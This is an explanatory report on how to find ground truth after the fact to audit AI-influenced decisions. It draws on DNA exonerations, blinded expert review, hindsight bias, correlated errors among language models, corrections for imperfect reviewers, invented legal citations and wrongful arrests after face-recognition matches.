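# Finding ground truth after the fact to audit AI-influenced decisions

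## What did DNA exonerations show, and why could they?

A retrospective audit checks, after decisions have taken effect, how many of them were wrong and why. The decisions here are AI-influenced, meaning that an AI system makes a decision about a person, or a human makes one after seeing the system's output. For example, a judge may read a computed risk score before setting bail, or a radiologist may examine a scan that software has marked. To tell whether such a decision was right, an auditor needs ground truth, which is the fact the decision was meant to track (guilt, disease, ability to do the job), established independently of the decision. That fact is unknown on the day of the decision, and in most cases nobody finds it out later.

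American criminal courts were in much the same position until 1989, when DNA testing first cleared a man after his conviction. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989 – 2020)* lists 375 such people, who had served 14 years on average. These cases gave researchers a set of serious decisions that were almost certainly wrong.

One of these decisions sent John Jerome White to prison for life. Brandon Garrett describes the case in his *Introduction* to a 2012 law review symposium on wrongful convictions. An elderly woman in Georgia told police that a well-built man with a round face had raped her. She picked White from a set of photographs, although he was skinny and she was not sure. Police then told her they had "caught somebody" and asked her to view a live lineup of five men. White was the only one whose photograph she had already seen, and she picked him again.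 At the 1980 trial she pointed him out, an analyst from the state crime laboratory testified that hairs from the scene were similar enough to White's to share an origin, and the jury convicted him. Years later, DNA testing showed that the hairs were not White's. The rapist was James Edward Parham, who had been in the same lineup, not as a suspect but as a filler who happened to be in jail.

The witness in effect had to decide whether each of the five men was the attacker. Picking White was a false positive (a wrong "yes"), and passing over Parham was a false negative (a wrong "no"). At a trial, convicting an innocent person is a false positive and acquitting a guilty one is a false negative. Post-conviction DNA testing can reveal only the false positives, because only convicted people ask for it.

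### The trials and the appeals

*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) was the first study of how courts had treated people whom DNA later exonerated. It covered the first 200 such people in the United States, up to April 2007. Courts had convicted 141 of rape, 12 of murder and 44 of both, and only nine had pleaded guilty. Garrett coded the evidence at each trial. For the 133 people whose later appeals had produced written rulings, he also coded every legal claim they raised and how the judges handled it. As a comparison, he randomly selected 121 other convicts, each matched to an exoneree by state, crime and period. Their cases had no DNA testing, so some of them may be innocent too.

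| Evidence supporting the conviction | First 200 DNA exonerees | Comparison group (85 cases with information) |
|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness identification | 79% | 76% |
| Forensic evidence | 57% | 24% |
| Informant testimony | 18% | 11% |
| Confession | 16% | 19% |

Many trials had more than one kind of evidence, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The often-repeated 79% means that eyewitnesses identified 158 innocent people. But eyewitnesses were nearly as common in the comparison group, so the figure does not show on its own that eyewitness evidence goes wrong more often than other evidence. The gap in forensic evidence seems more informative, but Garrett suspects that it comes at least partly from having less information about the comparison group, since newspapers had covered the exonerees and rulings may leave out evidence that nobody challenged.

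Proving a defendant innocent also proves some kinds of evidence false, but not all. If a witness identified him as the culprit, the witness was wrong. But an analyst who testified that his blood type fitted the sample may have been correct. Blood typing, the most common forensic method in these trials, sorts people into a few large groups, and about 40% of the population has type O. The jury may have given the analyst's testimony too much weight.

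Researchers could use the DNA results to infer what had happened during interrogations. Thirty-one of the 200 exonerees had falsely confessed, and 18 of those were under eighteen, had an intellectual disability, or both. Judges had found the confessions convincing because they contained details that the public did not know. A federal appeals court stressed that Earl Washington, whom a Virginia court had sentenced to death, had supplied such details "without prompting". But Washington was innocent and had not been at the scene, so if the details were truly secret, he can only have learned them from the police. Garrett later found accurate details of the crime in 36 of 38 false confessions by DNA exonerees, so Washington's case was not unusual in this respect. It is harder to tell whether officers fed suspects these details deliberately or revealed them through leading questions, because police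 had recorded at most selected portions of the interrogations. In 2006 a federal jury found that a state investigator had fabricated Washington's confession.

Appeals did little to catch any of this. Before the DNA results, courts had reversed the convictions of 14% of the 133 exonerees with written rulings. Death penalty cases raise that figure because courts reverse them far more often than others. Without them, the rate was 9%, compared with 10% in the comparison group. Each of those two percentages rests on roughly a dozen reversals, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but these figures don't suggest that courts were more likely to reverse the convictions of innocent people than those of other appellants.

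Twenty-nine exonerees argued that police had steered the eyewitness, and ten directly challenged their confessions under the Constitution. Courts rejected all of these claims. None of the exonerees brought a federal claim that directly attacked the forensic evidence. This is partly because appeal courts mostly review whether the trial followed the rules, and few constitutional claims let a prisoner argue simply that a piece of evidence was wrong. But judges did form views about guilt. They often excused trial errors as harmless because the remaining evidence looked strong, and in some cases they called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming".

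### Why DNA could settle the matter

The first reason is that the DNA evidence was independent. A second trial with the same witnesses would probably have ended the same way, because the victim was by then certain and the analyst had a professional opinion to defend. The DNA in the hairs was a trace of the crime that neither the victim's memory nor the detectives' theory could alter, so it could contradict both.

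The test was also close to certain. The modern method compares thirteen regions of the DNA in a crime-scene sample with the same regions in a person's DNA. Garrett cites an estimate that two unrelated white Americans would match at all thirteen once in 575 trillion comparisons. People can still mishandle or misreport a test. Faulty DNA evidence had helped convict three of the 200 exonerees, and there had been scandals at DNA laboratories in at least seventeen states. The method is more credible in practice because the results often went against the people who requested them. In about 60% of the cases in which the Innocence Project had requested testing, the result implicated its own client.

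DNA tests require surviving biological evidence, and its survival depended heavily on luck. In Chicago, the evidence against Ronnie Bullock, convicted of raping a nine-year-old girl, had gone missing. It turned up in 1994, and a DNA test cleared him after eleven and a half years in prison. The Supreme Court rejected Larry Youngblood's complaint that police had failed to preserve the biological evidence in his case properly. Twelve years later, laboratories could test such degraded samples, and the result proved him innocent. In 1974, a Detroit court sentenced Edward Carter to life for a rape committed while he was in custody for theft. When he asked for a DNA test some thirty years later, the samples no longer existed. *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know* (Gross, 2017) describes how he was freed anyway. A police officer who had helped in the search became curious, found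 fingerprints from the scene and sent them to the FBI on his own initiative. They matched a convicted sex offender. None of these outcomes came from a policy of keeping evidence for future audits, which is why retention periods, the rules on how long a record must be kept, matter later in this report.

Finally, somebody had to want the answer. Innocent convicts knew they had not committed the crime, so they had a reason to keep asking for years, often while police or prosecutors refused them access to the evidence. Organisations grew up to help them. The National Registry of Exonerations, which three American universities run, lists all known exonerations since 1989. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 147 exonerations for 2024, and innocence organisations or special units in prosecutors' offices took part in 93 of them. People affected by an AI-influenced decision often have no comparable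 knowledge. An applicant whom a program ranked low may never learn of the ranking, and she cannot be sure that she would have done the job well.

The 147 people exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to prison, and they brought the Registry's total to 3,646. The count for a given year grows as old cases surface, and the Registry has since found eleven more exonerations for 2024. Its next report, quoted in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (Levy, 2026), gives 97 exonerations for 2025 as of April 6, 2026. That is the lowest total in any of its annual reports since the 2013 report, though it will also rise.

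DNA played a part in 23% of the 1,900 exonerations that the Registry had listed by October 2016, according to Gross, who edited the Registry. The rest needed other proof. In Detroit, a shop's surveillance video cleared Rayshard Futrell of murder by showing him near the scene in clothes quite unlike the gunman's. In Houston, scores of people had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory reported that the substances were not illegal drugs. Such evidence can be as good as a DNA result, but it is less regularly available. According to the National Registry of Exonerations (2014) in its report on 2013, proving innocence is straightforward when the real offender's DNA is available and does not match the defendant's, and harder otherwise.

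### What the exonerations leave open

DNA testing shows who left biological material behind. That usually decides the case when a stranger commits a rape, and it decides some murder cases. It is little use in a fraud case, or in a rape trial where the defendant says the woman consented. *Failed Forensics*, a 2012 book by the law professor David Harris, cites expert estimates that police recover testable biological evidence in only 5 to 10% of criminal cases.

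This selection affects which errors appear most often. The victim's identification tends to be the main evidence in rapes by strangers, so DNA exonerations include many mistaken eyewitnesses, as Garrett points out. Among the exonerations of 2024, of which 58% were for homicides and 6% for sexual offences, the National Registry of Exonerations found mistaken identification in 26% and perjury or false accusation in 72%. Reform priorities based on the DNA cases alone would have given lying witnesses low priority.

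A set of known errors also doesn't show what caused them. If false confessions turn up in many wrongful convictions, that could mean that confessions mislead juries, or that they are common whenever police have charged an innocent person. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with innocent defendants who were not convicted. *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, Carrano and colleagues, 2012) makes this comparison with 460 cases, which include both wrongful convictions and "near misses", in which prosecutors had indicted an innocent person but the case ended in an acquittal or a dismissal. The researchers coded both groups in the same way and used regression to identify the features that distinguished them.

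Ten factors distinguished innocent defendants who were convicted from those who were indicted but not convicted. Four were the defendant's age, the defendant's criminal record, how punitive the state was, and whether a relative testified for the defence. The others were forensic error, an honest misidentification, lies by someone who was not an eyewitness, the prosecution's failure to hand over evidence that helped the defence, a weak defence case and, more surprisingly, a weak prosecution case. False confessions, race effects and errors by officials appeared at statistically similar rates in both groups. Gould and colleagues conclude that these probably make an innocent suspect more likely to be indicted, but not more likely to be convicted after that.

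This means that confessions contribute to wrongful convictions at an earlier stage, by leading police to charge innocent people, which is useful to know if one wants to prevent the error. The comparison includes only people whose innocence came to light, and it leaves out suspects whom police dropped before an indictment. Still, the design applies directly to AI. Suppose an auditor gathers a hundred wrongly refused benefit claims and finds that software had flagged eighty of them as suspicious. She has learned very little until she knows how often the software flagged claims that officials later decided correctly.

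The hardest thing to get from exonerations is the error rate, meaning the share of all decisions of a given kind that were wrong, whether or not anyone noticed. The known cases alone don't reveal it, but Harris used them to estimate a similar rate in *Failed Forensics*. About 25% of exonerees had made false confessions or other incriminating statements, and Harris inferred that about 25% of all criminal cases should involve false statements. *Looking Backwards* (2014), a post on a forensic science blog, uses an invented example to show why this inference fails.

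If 230 of 1,000 defendants confess, 23 of them falsely, and courts convict 90% of those 23, the result is about 21 wrongful convictions. If courts also convict 80% of the 770 defendants who did not confess, and one in ten of those convictions is wrongful, that adds about 62. A researcher who later found all 83 wrongful convictions would see a false confession in 25% of them, even though only 2.3% of the 1,000 defendants had falsely confessed and 90% of the confessions were true. Other starting numbers could produce the same 25% with quite different rates of false confession. Calculating the rate therefore requires more than the known wrongful convictions. It also requires knowing how many defendants confess truthfully or not at all, and how often courts convict each group.

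Gross is equally firm that nobody can observe wrongful convictions as a whole when they happen, and that no research strategy will find them all afterwards. He infers from patterns in the Registry that false convictions outnumber exonerations by orders of magnitude, but he does not think that exonerations can give the overall rate. Existing estimates cover narrow groups. The best known is that 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. A later section discusses how to estimate errors that mostly stay hidden. The first problem with estimating a rate from DNA tests is that nobody had kept a list of the convicts whose guilt the tests confirmed. When Garrett looked for these convicts, he could identify only 63, though at least a hundred more existed.

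### How sure were the eyewitnesses at first?

An auditor can know the truth about guilt in every case and still be stuck, as a dispute among psychologists over the DNA exonerations shows. Both sides agree that a witness's confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy, because it tends to grow between the lineup and the trial. They disagree about the confidence a witness expresses at the first identification. The memory researcher John Wixted considers it the most important sign of whether an identification is reliable, and he has cited the exonerations in support. He told a New York jury in 2019 that there was a record of the first identification in 91 of the cases, and that the mistaken witness had expressed doubt at the time in all 91.

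The number comes from Garrett's files, but *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) replies that the files do not support this. Mistaken identifications figured in 190 of the first 250 DNA exonerations, and Garrett had obtained trial records for 161 of those. In 34 cases, witnesses testified that they had been uncertain at first. In 64, they had initially picked another suspect, a filler (a lineup member whom police do not suspect, like Parham) or nobody. In 15, they had said that they never saw the attacker's face. Some cases fit more than one of these descriptions, and 91 of the 161 fit at least one.

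Those 91 cases tend to support Wixted's view, since a witness who first picks somebody else, or nobody, is probably not sure of the man she later accuses. But Wixted and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in none of the exoneration cases had a witness been "both mistaken and highly confident". To support that claim, they would need to know how confident the witnesses were in the other 70 cases, and nobody knows that. Lawyers did not always ask at trial how sure the witness had been at the lineup. They may have raised only the glaring problems, so where a transcript doesn't cover the witness's initial confidence, she could have been either doubtful or certain. Even the 34 admissions of doubt are witnesses' recollections at trial of how they felt during an earlier police procedure. Police had recorded the whole identification in four of the 161 cases.

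Both sides know from the DNA results that the witness was wrong in all 161 cases, but they lack a record of how sure the witness first claimed to be. Those statements were made at police stations decades ago, when police did not normally write them down. Even a full set of them would cover only mistaken witnesses, so researchers could learn only how often mistaken witnesses had been sure. A juror wants to know how often sure witnesses are mistaken, which also requires a record of what accurate witnesses said at first. A hospital that wants to audit AI advice on scans has the same problem if later tests reveal which patients had cancer but nobody stored what the software displayed, or what the radiologist thought before looking at it.

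## What makes later evidence good enough to judge a decision?

Both sides in the dispute over eyewitnesses accept the DNA results as the truth. Few audits have evidence that good, and most have to rely on a reference standard, which is a test, outcome or review that the audit treats as the truth even though it may be wrong. Medical researchers have long worked this way because most conditions have no single error-free test, as Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. A study can then show only how well a test agrees with the reference standard, according to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. If the reference standard is a panel of doctors, and an AI system misses the same small tumours as the panel, the study will count those misses as correct answers.

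AI developers often use "ground truth" more loosely, to mean the labels in a system's training data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes a hiring tool whose training data label each person as a good candidate or not. If those labels record a manager's opinion, an audit that reuses them tests only whether the tool reproduces that opinion. The article also describes a health care organisation that piloted five AI tools, all of which came with impressive performance figures. Several did extremely poorly in the pilots.

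### Three meanings of "wrong"

An auditor also has to settle what counts as an error. A decision can be wrong about the facts, break the rules, or be unreasonable given what the decision-maker knew at the time.

An Arizona jury convicted Larry Youngblood of molesting a boy, and DNA later cleared him. His case shows that whether a verdict was correct is a separate question from whether the police acted lawfully or the jurors reasonably. The conviction was wrong, but the Supreme Court found that the way police had stored the evidence did not violate the Constitution, because losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's rights only if the police acted in bad faith. It is harder to say whether the jurors were unreasonable. The boy had picked Youngblood out of a photo lineup, but expert witnesses had testified that timely tests on properly stored samples might have cleared him completely.

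An error rate counts every decision that was factually wrong, including mistakes for which nobody is to blame. Breast cancer researchers separate blameless mistakes from poor reading when they study interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists reviewed each woman's earlier scan and sorted it into one of three groups: the cancer was not visible, it showed signs too subtle to count as missed, or the original readers had missed or misinterpreted it. Only the third group suggests poor reading, although some women in the other two may already have had cancer when they were told they were clear.

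### Five kinds of later evidence

| Later evidence | Independence from the decision | Accuracy | Coverage | Delay | Could the decision have altered it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better physical test | High | High, if laboratories handle it properly | Low, because material must survive | Often years | Rarely |
| Outcome that followed | Medium | Mixed, because bad luck can follow a sound decision | Medium | Days to years | Often |
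| Fresh review by experts | Low to medium, because they share the file and the training | Medium | High | Short | Only through what went into the file |
| Forced or accidental change | High | Good for groups, poor for individuals | Low | Unpredictable | Little, but other changes may coincide |
| Stored material and a newer tool | Low to high, depending on the tool | Often better than the original reading | High where material survives | Until the tool exists | Through what people chose to store |

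A better physical test comes closest to settling the facts, and DNA testing is the benchmark. The outcome that followed a decision is easier to get, but the decision may have changed it. Suppose a risk tool predicts that a defendant will miss his court date, the judge releases him under supervision, and he turns up. The prediction may have been wrong, or the supervision may have worked. If the judge jails him instead, he has no chance to miss the date, so the prediction can't be checked.

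Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a prediction tool in use amounts to an intervention, and that evaluators should study its effects on decisions and outcomes as well as its accuracy. Some sepsis warning systems, for example, have led hospitals to treat more patients. If an alert prompts early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records.

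Experts can review any decision that left a record, but they disagree a good deal. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five outside radiologists reread 239 scans from a Norwegian screening trial without knowing what had happened to the women. The set included 91 scans of women whose cancer was detected in the next screening round. One radiologist marked 16 of these as at least slightly suspicious, and another marked 45. Of the 90 scans from women whose next screening found nothing, 43 got such a mark from at least two radiologists. The mildest mark meant only "probably benign", but in that programme one reader giving it is enough to send a scan for discussion. An auditor who treated two such marks as proof of a missed cancer would wrongly conclude that cancer had been missed in nearly half of the healthy women's scans.

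Occasionally a new law, a court order or a computer failure changes decisions for reasons unrelated to the individual cases, revealing outcomes that nobody would otherwise have seen. In 2017 New Jersey moved from cash bail and judges' discretion towards a computed risk assessment, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. Some of the people released under the new system would have stayed in jail under the old one, so their later behaviour is evidence about whether judges had been detaining people needlessly, though it can't show which people. Liu and colleagues also warn that such tools often arrive with other reforms, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

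### Why a newer AI may repeat the old error

Running stored scans, transcripts or job applications through a stronger AI is cheap and can be done for every case whose material survives. It works well as a check only if the stronger AI makes different mistakes from the one that influenced the decision.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A newer, better model's errors are therefore not necessarily more independent of other models' errors.

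The same researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs, and again found that the models departed from human ratings in similar ways. This result is less clear because the human raters may have been wrong in some of those cases. The researchers also used one model to grade others on the multiple-choice questions. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. A stronger AI that audits a weaker one's old advice could overrate that advice for the same reason.

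Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely cause, since all three models are trained on large parts of the public internet. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. On one data set, averaging all 15 did not reduce their shared error, although it would have shrunk independent errors almost fourfold. Removing items with suspect answers changed little, which suggests that mistakes in the answer key did not cause the pattern.

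Agreement between an old AI and a new one is weak evidence that a decision was right. It is weakest when the newer system learned from records of the old decisions, since it may have learned to imitate them. Disagreement is more useful, because an auditor can use it to choose which cases to check by other means.

### Reviewers who know how it ended

Human reviewers have a different weakness. They usually review a case because something went wrong, and they find it hard to ignore that when judging what somebody should have done.

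Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested it on 76 Stanford students using a story about a drawbridge in Duluth. An operator who watched the bridge through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Some students, acting as members of a planning committee, heard the evidence, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. The others, acting as jurors, heard almost the same evidence after a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city made its decision, but 57% held the city liable. The judge also warned half of these jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine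 how events might have gone differently, but this made no measurable difference.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 study of hindsight bias, lists one success and two failures. But Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment that found the bias in professionals. Among 84 German judges, those who knew that harm had followed thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

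Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds are known. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic experiment on this bias with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded, and others that it failed. Those who read that it failed rated the decision to operate much lower, by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said that outcomes should not count.

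Expertise doesn't remove the effect. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011) summarises a 1991 trial in which experienced anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the patient's injury was lasting or temporary. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was lasting.

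An outcome may still be evidence about the earlier risk or the quality of the decision, and *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for failing to consider this systematically. If nobody knows how often a river floods, a flood in the bridge's first winter is a reason to raise the estimate of flood risk. Some of the gap in the Duluth experiment could reflect that kind of reasoning, although the judge had told jurors not to use it. That reasoning would not be justified in the heart operation example, because everyone knew the risk was 8%.

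The usual remedy is blinded review, in which the reviewer sees the evidence that was available at the time but not the outcome. It works best when reviewers don't know they are looking at problem cases. A pilot study described in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* mixed scans taken before interval cancers were diagnosed into radiologists' routine work. Reviewers who knew which scans these were called some of them positive more often than reviewers who did not. The two radiologists who sorted interval cancers by visibility used a weaker safeguard. They looked at the screening scan before the later diagnostic one, but they already knew that every woman in the set had developed cancer.

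Reviewers should not see the AI's advice either. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community conversations. Some of them saw labels suggested by an AI and tended to adopt them. When the researchers used these people's labels as the ground truth, the AI's measured performance rose significantly. An audit could overstate the AI's performance in the same way if its reviewers can see the AI's output.

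Knowing the advice also changes whom people blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which mock jurors judged the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They sided with the patient 56% of the time when the story mentioned no AI, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it. The AI's answer should not affect their judgment of whether the bleed was visible, but it is relevant to whether the radiologist acted reasonably, because she knew about the warning.

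A reviewer can answer both questions in order. They first judge the scan alone and commit to an answer, then see the advice and judge whether the radiologist responded to it sensibly. The outcome stays hidden from them throughout.

### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Blinded reviewers still make mistakes, and these can badly distort the result when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, a true error rate of 5%. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong decisions will find 40 of them. If the same reviewer also marks 10% of the 950 right decisions as wrong, that adds 95. The audit's error count is then 135, or 13.5% of all decisions, but about 70% of those 135 decisions were right.

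A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer condemns, here 0.80. Specificity is the share of right decisions that the reviewer clears, here 0.90. The reported rate is made up of wrong decisions caught and right decisions condemned:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

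In the example this is (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.035 / 0.70, which equals the true rate of 5%. The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for cases where an AI does the reviewing. They also show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this reviewer, the dividing line is a true rate of one third.

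Readers can infer little from the reported error rate alone if nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a reported rate of 13.5% implies a true rate of about 11% if specificity is 0.95, 5% if it is 0.90, and 2% if it is 0.88. If specificity is 0.865, the true rate would be zero, meaning that every decision reported as wrong would have been right.

The auditor then has to measure the reviewer's accuracy on a large calibration sample of decisions for which better evidence has already established the truth. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give, testing the reviewer on 100 right and 100 wrong decisions would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points on either side of the 5%, however many decisions the audit covered. Raising the number of right decisions to 1,000 would cut the margin to under three points. Most of the uncertainty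 comes from the reviewer's specificity, because when errors are rare, nearly all the decisions under review are right.

When samples are small, the correction can produce impossible error rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether AI systems recommend titles that exist in a catalogue, the specificity for one catalogue was based on three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the reviewer flags right and wrong decisions equally often, and the formula divides by zero. The correction also cannot recover the error rate when a reviewer finds nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI reviewer flagged no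 defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected rate was zero or less.

Finally, the correction assumes that the reviewer does about as well on the audited decisions as on the calibration sample, which may contain easier cases. Measuring the AI's own accuracy adds another condition. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that the standard methods for correcting such a reference standard require it to err independently of the test being evaluated. An AI reviewer trained on much the same data as the original system is likely to fail that condition. It might catch 80% of the wrong decisions in a calibration sample but almost none of those where it would have made the same mistake.

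## What can reveal errors in courts, policing and public benefits?

An auditor can confirm some errors with almost no help from a reviewer. If a language model invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, anyone can search the law reports and see that the case isn't there. The law reports are independent of the mistake because neither the lawyer nor the model can alter them, just as the DNA was independent of the witness who picked John Jerome White. Wrongful arrests and fraud findings take more work to confirm, and it may be impossible to confirm that a prediction that somebody is dangerous was wrong.

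### Invented citations

In 2023 two lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline challenged the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, records the fine in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database he started in April 2025 to find out how common the problem was. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI had invented.

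The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 23, 2026 it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The growth may be slowing, since Charlotin counted 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. He credits the decline mostly to better AI models. But the other 944 cases date from earlier years, and the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, so many older cases must have turned up later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, so none of these counts gives an error rate.

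Judges have issued rulings with the same kind of mistake. On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misreported how several earlier cases had ended and quoted passages that those cases didn't contain. According to The Washington Times (2025), a lawyer for the company pointed out the errors in a letter on July 22 and said people had already cited the opinion as precedent in other lawsuits. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that his chambers had published an early draft by mistake.

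Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar explanation for an order of July 20, 2025 that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that it didn't contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. Wingate (2025) says that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that the draft had skipped the usual review. He replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited a case that does not exist. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that on October 22, 2026 an appeals court vacated the injunction that had followed and gave the case to another judge. Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and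 the appeals judges called it lucky that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

In both cases, the losing side found the errors. It knew the case and had a reason to check every line, but finding the errors did not show that the ruling was wrong. Neals issued a corrected opinion in August 2025 and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The appeals court in the Mississippi case left open whether the state law is constitutional. One of its judges had asked whether anyone could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, but the law reports can't show whether they did.

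A brief can be unsound even if all its citations exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A free tool can search more than 18 million citations for a case. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, can show that a real case is no longer good law. Somebody has to read the cited case to find out whether it supports the brief's point. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the client's case is likely to notice that the brief concedes a point the client could have won. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

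A Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how a misstatement can survive a correction. The defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief, then filed a new version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Checking only whether the cited cases existed would not have caught the errors in either version.

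Invented citations have helped auditors partly because they show that nobody checked the document. If AI tools increasingly look up real cases before citing them, invented citations will become rarer, but the tools may still misread those cases. The count in Charlotin's database could therefore fall without any improvement in legal reasoning.

### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns the photographs that look most similar, even if the culprit is not in the database.

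In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a camera image to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Detectives had not checked where she was when the withdrawals took place. Yu and Wessler point out in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that her social media posts carried location tags placing her in Oklahoma.

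Yu and Wessler, who work for the American Civil Liberties Union, count Williams as the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. The arrests date from February 2019 to August 2025. In several of these cases, the person arrested looked visibly different from the person in the picture. Michael Oliver's arms were covered in tattoos, and Porcha Woodruff was heavily pregnant. The man police wanted was eight inches shorter than Trevis Williams and weighed seventy pounds less. Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

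Witnesses rarely provide an independent check on a facial recognition match. The software picks somebody who resembles the culprit, and police then put that person's photograph in a lineup with photographs of people who resemble the culprit less. In at least seven of the fourteen cases, a witness chose the wrong person from such a lineup. Two witnesses picked Robert Dillon, a Florida man, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The same resemblance could have misled both the software and the witnesses. Detroit police accepted this point in a legal settlement and may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup.

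Fourteen is certainly an undercount. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after face-recognition matches and that many never knew the technology had been used. An unknown number of those matches were correct, so dividing fourteen by the number of arrests would not give an error rate either.

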